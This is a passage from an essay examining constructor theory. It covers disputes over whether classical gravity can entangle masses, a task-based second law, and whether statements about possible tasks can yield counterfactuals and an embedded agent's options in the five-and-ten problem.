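Aziz and Howl argue that entanglement would not even settle the question about gravity. The usual reasoning treats each mass as a particle in a gravitational field. In quantum field theory, the best available theory of matter, each mass is an excitation of a matter field that extends through space, and two masses can affect each other by exchanging virtual particles of matter (short-lived disturbances of the field that no detector records directly). Aziz and Howl let this matter field interact with a classical gravitational field and calculated the effect in successive orders of approximation. The second and third orders gave no entanglement, but the fourth included a process in which the masses exchange virtual matter. Because the strength of this process depends on the distance between the masses, they become entangled.

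This effect grows much faster with mass than the one from quantum gravity. The quantum phase rises as M²t, while Aziz and Howl's amplitude rises as M⁶t² for objects of a given radius. At 10⁻¹⁴ kg their effect is far too small to be mistaken for the quantum one, but it becomes significant near the Planck mass, about 10⁻⁸ kg. They conclude that it won't interfere with near-future experiments like Bose's. They also note that experimenters may prefer heavier masses and shorter times, because the signal rises as M² and the damage from gas collisions only as M^(2/3). The classical effect would start to matter at those heavier masses.

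Objections to Aziz and Howl's calculation appeared within weeks. In their first reply, *Classical Gravity Cannot Mediate Entanglement by Local Means* (2025), Marletto and Vedral call the impossibility "an information-theoretic truth, which transcends particular formalisms". Marletto, Oppenheim and colleagues (2025) check the calculation in *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement*. In the approximation Aziz and Howl use, every term acts on only one of the two masses, and such terms cannot entangle them. Marletto, Oppenheim and colleagues attribute the entanglement to a term that Aziz and Howl drop at one stage and keep at another. They also show with a two-qubit example that keeping only some terms of a series can produce entanglement that is absent from the full sum. Diósi (2025) reaches the same conclusion with an exact calculation in *No, classical gravity does not entangle quantized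 matter fields*. *A demonstration that classical gravity does not produce entanglement* (2025) uses a geometrical version of Newtonian gravity to argue that if gravity is classical and the masses become entangled, something other than gravity must have supplied the force.

Marletto, Oppenheim and colleagues have a fallback as well. Even if the calculation were right, quantum matter would be carrying the entanglement and gravity would only be switching it on. An experimenter who turns on a laser can cause two atoms to become entangled, but the experimenter is not what entangles them. (Jonathan Oppenheim has an unusual stake in the matter, since he has a theory of classical gravity that a positive result would probably refute.)

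Di Biagio (2025), in *Gravity-induced entanglement is not a theory-independent witness of nonclassicality*, finds the arguments of Diósi and of Marletto's group flawed because both overlook that the classical field links the two masses to all the other vibrations of the matter field, and that these vibrations can carry the entanglement. He sees no concrete evidence that Aziz and Howl's calculation is wrong. The calculation may still have little relevance to real objects, because the particles of any solid test mass are bound together, and *Aziz and Howl's Gravity-Induced Entanglement Channel is Essentially Classical Mechanics* (2026), another critique, cites 2025 work on how binding potentials suppress entanglement carried by matter.

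Di Biagio's larger point does not depend on who is right about this. He accepts the theorems, including the one from constructor theory, and examines what they assume about locality. They assume that the gravitational field has a state of its own, separate from the states of the masses, and that all influence between the masses passes through the field in rounds, from one mass to the field and then from the field to the other mass. These two assumptions differ from the rule that no signal travels faster than light. Several theories predict entanglement by violating one or both assumptions.

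| Theory | Is gravity classical? | Does it predict entanglement? | Locality assumption it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised quantum gravity | No | Yes | One or the other, depending on the description |
| Quantum fields with classical gravity (Aziz and Howl) | Yes | Yes | Influence passes through the field |
| Diósi–Penrose model | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Oppenheim's theory | Yes | No | Neither, at least approximately |

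Whether gravity "mediated" the entanglement depends on which description physicists use, so no experiment can establish that it did. Electromagnetism has the same feature and is easier to follow. Physicists can describe charged particles and their field in several ways, called gauges, which give identical predictions. In the Coulomb gauge, the charges act on each other directly, so the field is not the only link between them, although no signal travels faster than light. In another gauge, due to Gupta and Bleuler, all influence passes through the field, but a constraint ties the field so tightly to the charges that it has no separate state. Di Biagio finds one description in which the field is the only link and another in which it has its own state, but none in which both are true.

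Constructor theory's principle of locality requires that any two substrates can be described as having their own states. Di Biagio's argument blocks the inference from this principle to the claim that two things interacting through a field interact only through it. It does not refute the principle itself, which the Coulomb gauge seems to satisfy. The 2026 review lists quantum field theory in curved spacetime and collapse models among the classical theories that entanglement would rule out. If Di Biagio is right, versions of both would survive because they do not meet the theorem's conditions.

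He still wants physicists to do the experiment and compare the measured amount of entanglement with what each theory predicts for various masses, distances and times. In the Diósi–Penrose model, for example, entanglement appears only below a critical distance, levels off and then slowly decays. Physicists ordinarily test rival laws of motion by comparing predictions with measurements, and this approach gives the constructor-theoretic argument a smaller role than its authors intended.

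### An exact second law

Constructor theorists also want to restate the second law of thermodynamics so that it makes some tasks strictly impossible at every scale. In the standard account, a broken egg could reassemble itself, but the odds against it are so large that nobody will ever see it happen. Hossenfelder objects that the standard account fits every observation, so nothing needs changing. Carroll thought the attempt worth making but "still a little aspirational".

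The restatement has some content of its own. An older, axiomatic version of the second law states that mechanical means alone can bring about some changes, such as the heating of Joule's water, but cannot reverse them. The weak point is the phrase "mechanical means". Since Planck, physicists have usually explained it as anything that behaves like a weight being raised and lowered, which is a picture more than a definition and hard to apply to a single atom. Marletto replaces the weight with a work medium, a substrate with attributes w₊, w₀ and w₋ that meets two conditions:

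- Changing w₊ to w₀ with no other effect is impossible, and so is the reverse, because either change would violate the conservation of energy.
- On two copies of the substrate, the task {(w₊,w₀)→(w₀,w₊), (w₀,w₀)→(w₊,w₋)} is possible.

An atom with three equally spaced energy levels meets the definition. It cannot drop a level on its own, but it can do so while a second, identical atom goes up a level. Two buckets of water at the same temperature do not meet it, because one cannot grow hotter while the other grows colder with no other change anywhere. Since the definition mentions only possible and impossible tasks, it applies to both atoms and steam engines and does not presuppose quantum theory.

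Constructor theory's definition of irreversibility is better, but it has not yet produced a new prediction. The only irreversibility test carried out so far is the photon experiment on the quantum homogenizer, in which the machine wore out faster when it made mixed states pure than when it made pure states mixed. Its designers derived the expected result from quantum theory, so the agreement shows that the new irreversibility is compatible with reversible laws but cannot favour constructor theory over those laws. Marletto and colleagues acknowledge this when they leave it to future experiments to determine how this irreversibility differs from the usual kind based on entropy.

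Their remaining proposals are more speculative. One tests the conjecture that organisms which deteriorate less in a noisy environment must contain more knowledge, which constructor theorists define as information that can cause transformations and keep itself in existence. Experimenters could expose organisms to heat or radiation and check whether those that deteriorate less also score higher on some proxy for knowledge, such as their capacity for correcting errors. But biologists would expect organisms with better repair mechanisms to survive radiation better anyway, so a positive result would do little to support constructor theory in particular.

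### Laws without time

Deutsch presents constructor theory as an alternative to a physics of initial states and laws of motion. One objection is that physics was never only that. The exclusion principle, for example, bars two electrons from sharing a quantum state and does not carry any state forward in time. (Not every critic agrees. Hossenfelder writes that all current fundamental theories do divide into an initial condition and an evolution equation, and that this may be a real limitation.)

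Adlam (2021), in *Laws of Nature as Constraints*, collects many more cases, though to argue for a new account of laws rather than to criticise Deutsch. One can formulate classical mechanics as a rule that picks out a particle's entire path by optimising a quantity along it. A solution of Einstein's equations of general relativity is a whole history of a universe rather than a state at a moment. Quantum information theory has principles such as the impossibility of copying an unknown state.

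These cases make the proposal less novel but more respectable, since physicists already accept laws that do not work by evolving a state forward in time. Most of these laws still differ importantly from Deutsch's. The path rule selects what a particle does but does not specify what anyone could do to it. Constructor theory's laws, as Adlam notes, concern what can happen repeatedly and reliably, so they do not forbid a single fluke. She doubts that such a law could be rewritten as a law of motion without losing this reference to repeatability and reliability, and she cites the long history of failed attempts to derive the second law from equations of motion.

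General relativity raises a harder problem. Some solutions of its equations describe universes with closed timelike curves, paths along which an object always travels into its own future yet arrives in its own past. In some of these universes, the curves are part of the structure of spacetime from the outset, and nothing inside the universe could have made them. General relativity permits such a universe, but "possible" in constructor theory applies to transformations that some device could bring about, so it is unclear how the theory could express that these universes are possible or that they are impossible.

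In *Constructor theory of time*, Deutsch and Marletto reply that this is a matter for subsidiary theories, which may allow or exclude closed timelike curves. This avoids a contradiction, but it also means that the list of possible tasks doesn't settle a large question about what the world could be like.

The curves also raise a problem for the composition principle, although none of these authors points this out. Adlam recalls the time traveller who shoots his grandfather before his parent is conceived. Philosophers such as John Earman avoid the paradox by supposing that further laws make the events along the curve consistent, so that the traveller always fails. In that case, travelling back and firing a gun are each possible, but the plan that combines them is not. Constructor theory's networks exclude loops, so the principle is not strictly false here. But an agent in such a universe could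 not rely on it to show that a plan made of possible steps is itself possible.

### Probabilities and a single history

Newton's laws let us calculate the planets' orbits from their present positions and velocities. Carroll asked how the theory could instead explain Kepler's ellipses from statements about what can and cannot happen. Marletto answered that one could not derive the exact shape of an orbit from such statements. Conservation laws and similar principles narrow down the possible laws of motion, which are then used to calculate the orbit. When Carroll suggested that the principles would permit a universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, she agreed. Energy and angular momentum would also be conserved in that universe.

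She hopes that further, still unknown principles will explain features like the inverse square. Even then, she would expect several laws of motion to fit the principles. In the 2026 review, Marletto and colleagues suggest a candidate for the ultimate principle: "in the vicinity of every possible task, there exist tasks that are impossible." They adapt it from Constantin Carathéodory's form of the second law, that near every state of a thermodynamic system there are others the system cannot reach without exchanging heat.

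Applying the candidate principle requires knowing which tasks are near one another, and its proponents say that a subsidiary theory can supply the measure of distance. But the principle is meant to select among subsidiary theories, so the theory being tested would also supply the measure used to test it. The basic definitions have a milder form of the same dependence. Ever more accurate performance makes sense only if some output states are closer to the target than others, and the subsidiary theory specifies both the states and their closeness. A constructor theorist can answer that the principles apply to each theory as a package, so any acceptable theory must define states and closeness so that certain tasks are possible. This answer is coherent, but it means that nobody can say which tasks are possible before choosing a theory of the usual kind.

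Probability causes a similar difficulty. Suppose one quantum measurement gives the result "up" 30% of the time and another gives it 70% of the time. Neither can reliably produce "up", so calling that task impossible in both cases does not distinguish them. Marletto responds by deriving the Born rule, quantum theory's recipe for probabilities, from possible tasks and some further conditions. The review proposes a test based on this derivation, in which physicists would loosen one of the conditions by an adjustable amount, work out the altered rule and compare it with experiment. The review acknowledges that confirming the ordinary rule would support the conditions only if they were necessary for it, and so far Marletto has shown only that they are sufficient.

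This limits what an agent can get from the theory. Emmy wants to know what would happen if she took the $10, and a principle compatible with many laws of motion is also compatible with many answers to that question.

### Whether principles explain anything

Einstein distinguished two kinds of theory. Some, like the kinetic theory of gases, build phenomena up from their parts, while others, like thermodynamics, start from general principles. The philosophers of physics Harvey Brown and Christopher Timpson have argued that such principles describe regularities without explaining them. On this view, "no perpetual motion machine is possible" summarises many failed attempts to build one, and forces and particles explain why they failed.

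Deutsch answers with the example of an inventor who keeps fitting better axles to a perpetual motion machine because nobody has told him about the conservation of energy. Marletto adds an argument about future theories in her conversation with Carroll. One can derive the conservation of energy from Newton's laws, but the derivation shows only that energy is conserved if those laws are true. It gives no reason to expect conservation to hold under the laws that replace them. If conservation is a principle in its own right, it also constrains laws that nobody has thought of yet, and physicists do rely on it when they guess at new ones.

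Carroll asked what constructor moves the Earth along its orbit. Marletto replied that the point is not to find one. A robot could keep the Earth on a chosen path more precisely than gravity does by nudging it occasionally, and nothing forbids such a robot. The principle of conservation of energy excludes every device, natural or artificial, that would move the Earth by creating energy from nothing.

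Both sides are right, but about different questions. The torque on the axle explains why this machine stopped, while the conservation law explains why the next one will stop too. Brown and Timpson's complaint is strongest when a principle's only support is the failures it summarises. Conservation of energy has much other support, but interoperability has less, since its main defence is that it fits everything physicists know about storing and copying information.

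### Rival frameworks

Other frameworks also sort transformations into possible and impossible ones. A resource theory is defined by a set of operations that count as free, and is used to work out what they can make. For example, if two laboratories can freely perform any local operation and exchange classical messages, they cannot create entanglement between them. Generalised probabilistic theories describe a system by its states, its transformations and the probabilities of measurement results, without assuming quantum theory. Process theories describe physics by how processes combine, in sequence or in parallel.

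Marletto and colleagues answer that resource theories only re-express known dynamical laws, while constructor theory includes new conjectured laws, such as interoperability. Generalised probabilistic theories treat probability as basic, and operational theories do the same with preparations and measurements. Constructor theory is meant to explain all of these.

Constructor theory's best-known theorem, that a classical go-between cannot entangle two quantum systems, does not clearly need the new foundation. Di Biagio lists four main proofs of it. One, by Galley and colleagues in 2022, uses generalised probabilistic theories and, like Marletto and Vedral's constructor-theoretic proof, covers systems that are neither quantum nor classical. Another, by Ludescher and colleagues in 2025, stays within quantum theory but allows unlimited rounds of interaction and infinite-dimensional systems, which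 the constructor-theoretic proof does not. Galley and colleagues have to assume probabilities, but anyone willing to do so can reach much the same conclusion without tasks.

*Constructor Theory as Process Theory*, by Gogioso and co-authors, translates the basic notions of constructor theory into process theory. If the translation works, the two theories share their rules for combining tasks, and constructor theory differs in the laws it conjectures and in its claim that possibility is more basic than dynamics. Experiments can bear on the laws, but it is hard to see how they could bear on that claim, because someone who takes dynamics as basic can accept every experimental result and regard constructor theory's principles as consequences of the dynamics.

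### Possibility without tasks

That claim is part of an old argument in philosophy. Humeans, named after David Hume, hold that the world consists only of particular facts about what happens where and when. On the most common Humean view, the laws of nature are the axioms of whichever summary of those facts best combines simplicity with strength. Such laws do not make anything happen, and no further facts about possibility underlie them.

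Adlam argues that Humeans have trouble with laws about what is possible. She thinks they can at best count an event as possible if it happens at some point and as impossible if it never does. Her counterexample comes from attempts to derive quantum theory from simple axioms, one of which is that a continuous, reversible transformation exists between any two pure states. Quantum theory allows infinitely many such transformations. If the universe contains only finitely many events, most of these transformations never happen, yet they are all possible according to the axiom. Deutsch's definition conflicts with the Humean account in the same way, because a possible task need never be performed.

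Humeans have a better option than the one Adlam gives them. They can call a task possible if the laws that best summarize what happens put no limit on how well a device could perform it. They can then agree with constructor theory about which tasks are possible, including in the case of flukes, while still treating only the facts about what happens as basic. They cannot accept Deutsch's order of explanation, in which the possibility statements come first and explain the laws of motion.

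Adlam rejects Humeanism and holds that facts about possibility and necessity are an objective part of the world. She treats constructor theory's statements as one kind of constraint among several, alongside path rules and the consistency conditions for closed timelike curves, and she thinks constraints fit best in a picture where they apply to the whole of history at once. On her account, possibility can be basic even though tasks are not. This is an advantage in general relativity, because a constraint on whole histories can permit or exclude a spacetime regardless of whether anything could build it.

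None of these writers has an embedded agent in mind, and their disagreement matters less to Emmy than it may seem. If "possible" meant "occurs", any task that nobody ever performs would be impossible, including every new plan she thinks of and turns down. Constructor theory, Adlam's constraints and the more careful Humean view all avoid that result. On each of these views, it can be a fact that some device could move the $10 bill from the table to a wallet, even if none ever does. Emmy can use that fact even if it turns out to follow from the laws of motion.

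## From what can happen to what would happen

It can be a fact that some device could move the $10 bill from the table to a wallet. To choose between the bills, Emmy needs to know what would happen if she took it. Three statements are easy to run together here:

- Moving a $10 bill from a table to a wallet is a possible task.
- Emmy is able to take the $10.
- If Emmy took the $10, she would be $10 richer.

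A task can be possible without a particular agent being able to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a reader who is able to stop for a cup of tea but unable to teleport to Jupiter, even if teleporting is possible in theory. On an analysis that goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore, you are able to do whatever you would succeed in doing if you tried. Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to this analysis. Which tasks count as an agent's options is a separate question.

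The last statement is a counterfactual conditional. Despite the name, its "if" part (the antecedent) may be true. A doctor might argue that Jones swallowed arsenic by saying that if he had, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he shows now. Conditionals of this kind suit a deliberating agent, which compares conditionals about all its options and will make one of the antecedents true.

Constructor theorists call claims about tasks "counterfactual", which can make these statements of possibility look like conditionals. Whether the possibility statements yield the conditionals is a real question, and Deutsch thinks they do.

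### The closest worlds

Suppose someone leaves a match unstruck. It seems true that if she had struck it, it would have lit, and false that it would have stayed unlit. Logic alone does not determine which conditional is true. *Laws of Physics* (2023) points out that laws of nature connect the two halves of such statements, and that rational deliberation depends on them.

Laws alone are not enough, because the match also has to be dry and surrounded by oxygen. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which facts we keep when we imagine the match being struck. We can't keep all the others, because one of them is that the match never lit. Keeping every fact that is logically consistent with striking the match doesn't solve this, because a match can be struck without lighting. We want to keep the facts that would still hold if she had struck the match, but identifying them requires a counterfactual,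 which is the kind of statement we were trying to explain.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, working at about the same time in the late 1960s and early 1970s, ranked whole possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one. Write A > C for "if A were so, C would be so". Assuming that some worlds are always closest, their account comes to this:

A > C is true if and only if C is true in all the closest worlds where A is true.

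In the closest worlds where she strikes the match, it is dry and there is oxygen, so it lights. The worlds where she strikes it in a room without oxygen are more distant, and in those it does not light. Adding information to the antecedent can therefore turn a true conditional into a false one. When several A-worlds tie for closest and C holds in only some of them, A > C is false. For a coin that nobody tosses, it is false that it would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails. If A holds in no world, A > C is true whatever C is, which is a problem for logically impossible antecedents.

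The main rival is the strict conditional, which requires C to hold in every relevant world where A holds, however distant. Its defenders explain the match example by saying that mentioning the airless room changes which worlds are relevant.

Both accounts depend heavily on the choice of worlds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity, and critics have disputed that measure ever since. In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes argues that standard accounts like Lewis's go wrong because they use one relation for both control and reasoning from evidence. The agent that kept left because only a cosmic ray would have sent it right made this mistake when it used an inference from evidence to judge what turning right would cause.

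### A structure that nobody builds

Deutsch considers engineers who conclude that a proposed structure would collapse if anyone built it. We regard this conclusion as meaningful whether or not the structure is built, and it may be the reason nobody builds it. Deutsch asks what such a statement can mean about the physical world if the structure never exists.

Some counterfactual conditionals are merely underspecified. Deutsch takes an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, one can argue that he would have used nuclear weapons or that he would have used catapults. The ambiguity goes away if we add that Caesar's staff had told him about modern weapons.

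The engineers' prediction is not ambiguous in this way, but it still has a problem. Once we know from the prediction that nobody will build the structure, we also know that if anyone builds it, beings from another galaxy will attack Earth.

This absurd conditional and the one in the five-and-ten problem are both material conditionals with false antecedents, so both are true. "If A outputs 10, then U outputs 0" is true because the agent never outputs 10, and any prediction about what follows if the structure is built is true because nobody builds it.

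The comparison also shows that a sound prediction can prevent its own test, so this can't be what is wrong with the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The agent acts on the proof and so never takes the $10, just as a client who heeds the engineers' warning never tests it. If the engineers had instead predicted an attack from another galaxy and frightened off the client, their claim would have been true as a material conditional and equally safe from refutation. An account of "would" has to accept the prediction of collapse and reject the prediction of attack, and the history of the project doesn't distinguish them.

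Deutsch's earlier answer, published in 1997, relies on the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which many universes exist in parallel. On this view, "it would have happened" can mean "it happened in another universe". By 2012 he thought this insufficient, because it covers only events that happen somewhere in the multiverse. It might cover Caesar, since in some universe a statistical fluctuation could produce a man with the right attributes and cause everyone to regard him as a military commander. But it fails for laws of physics. The principle of testability, for instance, requires that if a theory is false, a test that would expose it is possible. A theory that states an actual law is not false in any universe, so no universe contains the case that the principle describes.

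The answer is incomplete even for ordinary events. A multiverse rich enough to contain an accidental Caesar presumably contains universes where the structure collapses and a few where it stands through extraordinary luck, so each outcome "happened in another universe". To say what *would* happen, one has to choose which universes count, or weigh them, much as Stalnaker and Lewis rank worlds.

Deutsch's other examples show how widely science depends on such statements. A function is computable if a computer could be programmed to evaluate it for any whole number, including numbers that nobody will ever enter. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism rules out magnetic monopoles (isolated north or south poles), but it also predicts how they would affect electromagnetic fields if they existed, so physicists can build instruments to look for them. This counterfactual is useful even though its antecedent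 is impossible under the theory. Constructor theory allows for such counterfactuals by requiring subsidiary theories to characterise impossible tasks as well as possible ones.

Deutsch ends by saying that "it seems" every counterfactual statement essential in science or everyday life can be expressed in terms of which tasks are possible. He does not translate the engineers' prediction into these terms, so it is a good test of the claim.

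### One input and two possible outputs

Let x, y and z be attributes of a substrate, where no state belongs to both y and z. With a tick for "possible", constructor theory allows both of these to hold:

(x → y)✓ and (x → z)✓.

The possibility of a task, (x → y)✓, does not imply the counterfactual x > y. For example, one device could turn a die showing 3 to 4, and another could turn it to 5. If possibility implied the counterfactual, then if the die showed 3, it would next show 4, and it would also next show 5. On the Stalnaker–Lewis account, both conditionals can be true only if no world contains a die showing 3, but some worlds do.

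It fails because a task is possible if suitable devices could exist somewhere, while the conditional depends on what is acting on this die. Whether a task is possible does not even settle whether the change might happen. The air in a room might all drift into one corner, although that is an impossible task. Turning a die to 4 is a possible task, but a die at the back of a locked drawer may have no chance of turning to 4 today.

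In the engineers' case, it is possible to turn the new structure into rubble, and also possible to turn it into the same structure held up by steel props. A single possibility statement therefore fails the test of giving each option a definite outcome, because every outcome that some device could produce counts as possible. Deutsch's claim can hold only if a translation can use something more than a single possibility statement.

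### Three ways to recover "would"

Naming the constructor, isolating the substrate, or showing that every other output is impossible might close the gap between what can happen and what would happen. This is an inference from published definitions in constructor theory; the constructor theorists cited here do not propose these additions for that purpose.

The most direct approach is to name the constructor. The theory requires determinism, so once we specify the device as well as the die, only one outcome remains. The engineers' prediction becomes the claim that the site, with its soil, wind and gravity, is an approximate constructor for turning structures of this design into rubble. The site fits that description because it would bring down a second copy as readily as the first. Nothing about the site would turn a structure into an invasion from another galaxy, so the absurd conditional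 is false.

The same approach gives a sensible answer in the five-and-ten problem. If we treat the program U as a device that takes the agent's output as its input, U is capable of the task {5→5, 10→10} even if it only ever receives a 5. Taking the $10 would therefore pay $10. However, this treats the agent's output as coming from outside U, and an embedded agent has no ready-made boundary between itself and U.

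It also creates a problem within constructor theory, because the specification of a task must not mention the constructor. "This site is capable of flattening that structure" is a fact about a particular thing, and the theory's laws leave such facts out. One could make the device, C, part of the substrate, as Deutsch does to describe imperfect constructors. Then (C, x) → (C, y) is a possible task. But (C, x) → (C, z) may be possible too, since another device could take the die away from C and turn it to 5, so the possibility of the first task still doesn't determine what would happen.

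Isolation closes it by excluding further devices. Deutsch and Marletto call a substrate isolated when its attributes settle, without regard to anything else, which tasks on it alone are possible. The only constructor that could then "act" on it is a timer, which just runs alongside. Suppose that a timer T starts at 0 and reaches 1 after a fixed duration. A law of motion for an isolated substrate P can then be written as a possibility statement:

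((x, 0) → (x′, 1) on P ⊕ T)✓.

In words, if P has attribute x when the timer starts, it has attribute x′ when the timer finishes. With ever shorter timers, Deutsch and Marletto recover the rate at which P changes, and from that rate the differential equations of ordinary physics. They also infer that two identical isolated timers that start in the same state cannot end in different states.

This suggests a rule for "would". If P is isolated and has x, then it would have y when the timer finishes if and only if the task (x, 0) → (y, 1) is possible. When y and z share no states, the tasks leading to them from x cannot both be possible, so the contradiction about the die does not arise. For the engineers, P consists of the structure, the ground, the air and anything else near enough to matter. They predict that (standing, 0) → (rubble, 1) is possible for a timer of, say, one year. The prediction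 can be true even if nobody ever builds the structure.

The difficulty is that the antecedent, "a structure of this design stands on the site", is an attribute, and an attribute is a set of states. In some of these states a crew is already on its way with steel props, and in others an attack is imminent. If some states lead to rubble and others do not, then neither "rubble" nor "still standing" is a possible output for the whole set, and the rule gives no answer. The engineers avoid this by keeping the surroundings roughly as they are and adding only the structure. But then they have already decided which facts to keep, which is the problem Goodman raised.

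So isolation supplies half of what Stalnaker and Lewis need. With laws of motion from a subsidiary theory, it determines what follows from a given starting state, but not which state to start from. Emmy faces the same problem, because an isolated system large enough to contain the table also contains her. If she is going to take the $5, the system's actual state leads to her taking it. To value the $10, she has to start from a different state, and there are many in which she reaches for the $10. In some she has weighed things differently, and in others a cosmic ray has scrambled her circuits.

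The remaining approach requires no choice of device or starting state. If every task that leads from x to something other than y is impossible, no device could reliably turn x into anything else. This has to hold for each state in x separately, because a task can be impossible for a set of states taken together but possible for each one alone. The result resembles a strict conditional, since it covers every lawful arrangement of the surroundings.

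Conservation laws provide conditionals of this strength. Whatever anyone did to the contents of a sealed tank, they could not change its energy without a matching change elsewhere. But most predictions do not have this strength. Deutsch and Marletto point out that a constructor for changing an attribute will typically exist if no conservation law forbids the change. The same goes for preventing a change. In Deutsch's discussion of the ship of Theseus, the Athenians replace each plank as it decays, repeatedly performing the task of restoring the ship. Keeping the ship sound is therefore possible, yet it would rot if they left it alone.

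The engineers can get closer by specifying the resources. Keeping a structure of this design standing *with these beams and no other support* may well be impossible, because the load exceeds what such beams can carry. This translation probably fits Deutsch's theory best, since a task must specify everything it uses. But "no other support" reintroduces isolation. The translation is also slightly weaker than the engineers' claim that the structure would fall. It means only that nothing could reliably keep the structure up, and an impossible task can still happen once by chance.

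### Whether "possible" already contains "would"

A more basic objection is that constructor theory's definitions already contain the conditionals they are supposed to explain. In Deutsch's definition, a constructor is capable of a task if it delivers a permitted output "whenever it is presented with" a permitted input. If "whenever" refers only to what actually happens, the definition is again a material conditional. A brick that never encounters a die showing 3 has never failed to turn one to 4, so it would count as capable of that task and every other task it has never faced.

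To exclude the brick, we have to read the definition as a claim about what the device *would* do if it received the die. But then "possible" depends on "capable", and "capable" depends on "would", so explaining "would" through possible tasks is circular. The newer papers do not avoid this circularity. Marletto and colleagues define a constructor by what it can do "when presented with" its substrate, and the determinism requirement concerns the transformation that a device "would effect".

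The natural reply is that possibility is primitive, so the theory does not define it in terms of anything more basic. Marletto and colleagues call it primitive, though they add that one can model it within dynamical laws. Deutsch suggests that tasks themselves may be primitive, which would make their definition as sets of pairs of states provisional. On this view, the sentence about presenting a device with an input introduces the idea to people who think in ordinary terms, much as a teacher introduces electric charge by describing what charged balls do. Deutsch and Marletto accept that explaining the theory only in its own language would be circular.

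This reply is fair, since every theory leaves some terms undefined. But if possibility is undefined, nothing in its meaning leads from "possible" to "would", so constructor theory needs a separate rule to connect them. The rule for isolated substrates could do this, because both isolation and laws of motion can be expressed in terms of possible tasks. The determinism requirement would have to be reworded so that it, too, only excludes pairs of tasks from being possible together.

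Modelling possibility within dynamics is another way to avoid the circle. In the quantum model of a constructor, the unitary operator determines what the machine would do to any substrate, including one it never meets. But the counterfactual then comes from the laws of motion, not from the theory of tasks.

### Leong's argument that the circle is unavoidable

Chris Leong, a writer on decision theory, thinks every account of counterfactuals is ultimately circular. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he asks why agents do not construct crazy counterfactuals, such as the world exploding if he publishes his post.

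1. The obvious answer is that an agent with crazy counterfactuals would do badly.
2. To say this, we have to compare how different agents would do across some range of possible worlds.
3. We then have to decide which worlds belong in the range. We could include only the actual world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold, but we expect that an agent who planned for just those two would do badly.
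4. That expectation relies on a range of possible worlds again. An agent that starts with a set W will conclude that agents who plan with W decide best, except in the rare cases where the choice of set makes no difference. It confirms the set it began with.

Leong concludes that counterfactuals, or something very like them, are a primitive part of how we make sense of the world, and that we can understand them only from the inside. He compares this to Kant's view that the mind imposes certain basic concepts on experience. Unlike Kant, he lets evidence revise the starting point, as relativity revised ideas about space and time that Kant had thought certain. He admits he could not see how to turn this insight into a concrete theory. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (July 2022), he recalls the further problem that we can assess ways of handling circular reasoning only from within some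 framework, so the circularity recurs.

If Leong is right, constructor theorists are doing nothing unusual when they take possibility as primitive. But he regards counterfactuals as something we construct, while they regard possibility as a fact about the world. They can also check their choices without relying on imagined agents. If someone builds a device that performs a supposedly impossible task, that is evidence against the theory that forbade it. However, this check covers only the tasks that people attempt. For the rest, physicists extend the theory that has survived so far, and Leong can ask what makes that extension better than a crazier one that fits the same experiments.

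The pseudonymous writer tailcalled replied in January 2022 with *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, which won a prize Leong had offered for work on the circularity. Tailcalled argues that causality is real and counterfactuals are made up. The universe starts in some state and develops according to causal laws. A counterfactual is an altered version of that system, which we invent as a convenient way to ask questions about the real one.

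On this account, evolution explains why our inventions are sensible. It produced many organisms with slightly different DNA, and those that reasoned causally left more descendants. This describes what happened without appealing to what would have happened otherwise, but it does not show that the organisms did better *because* they reasoned causally. tailcalled finds the version with that causal claim more enlightening, but concedes that it may reintroduce Leong's circle.

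The reply also sketches a proof that if an AI designer can treat the future as a function of the program they deploy, the best program will act as though it followed causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by their effects. The proof assumes, among other things, that the program affects the world only through its output, which tailcalled acknowledges is unrealistic. This assumption excludes embedded agents, whose source code other agents may read. A commenter objected that judging whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory, which is close to Leong's original complaint.

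Another commenter suggested that the trouble comes from self-reference. People who treat conditionals about their own behaviour as the standard case may blame counterfactuals for paradoxes that self-reference produces. This is partly right, since Löb's theorem plays no part in an engineering study. But the trouble also arises without self-reference. Deutsch's engineers are not part of the structure they assess and prove nothing about their own reasoning, yet they face the conditional about the attack from another galaxy as soon as they know that nobody will build the structure.

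## Whether an agent's options are possible tasks

An engineer can work out whether a structure would collapse without asking who might build it, but Emmy has to consider what she herself can do. She needs a list of what she could do about the two bills on the table, given her body and knowledge, before she can ask how each option would turn out. Soares and Fallenstein assumed such a list, and constructor theory has a candidate for it.

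### Programs and repertoires

Cells make proteins with ribosomes, which join amino acids into chains. A strand of RNA specifies which protein the ribosome makes, so the same machinery makes a different protein when given different RNA. Deutsch calls the machinery without the RNA a programmable constructor, and the RNA serves as its program.

In *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014), Marletto argues that any device that can perform a complicated task accurately must contain something like this. She assumes that the laws of nature involve no design, so neither the elementary interactions nor the raw materials include a ready-made machine for the task. The device therefore has to follow a recipe of simpler steps. Marletto writes the recipe as a program P = (p₁, p₂, …, p_N), in which each instruction tells a programmable constructor V which sub-task to perform, when, and on which substrates. Each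 instruction is a value of an information variable, so a different instruction must have been possible.

A programmable constructor's repertoire is the set of tasks that it can be programmed to perform. Deutsch allows the programming to use up natural resources, but the amount must not depend on how often the constructor later performs the task or on which inputs it receives. For example, a robot may build itself a special tool before it starts work, as long as it does not need a new tool for every job.

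The most general programmable constructor would be a universal constructor, whose repertoire includes those of all the others. Deutsch thinks one is probably possible. A robot with hands like ours could follow any instructions that human engineers could follow. If some alien robot could do things that ours could not, we could join the two and add a device that passes each job to the right robot. Marletto and colleagues say the programme has yet to achieve a theory of the universal constructor, and suggest using programmable nanorobots or cells to look for a threshold between universal constructors and lesser ones.

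Emmy's options could be the tasks in her repertoire if she is a programmable constructor of any kind, universal or not. Deutsch points out that a computer is universal because of its ability to perform a class of computations, whether or not it ever performs them. Emmy's repertoire likewise depends on how she is built. It is the same on days when she takes the $5, and it doesn't change if somebody proves which bill she is going to take. None of the constructor theorists cited here offers this as an account of agency, but it follows naturally from their definitions.

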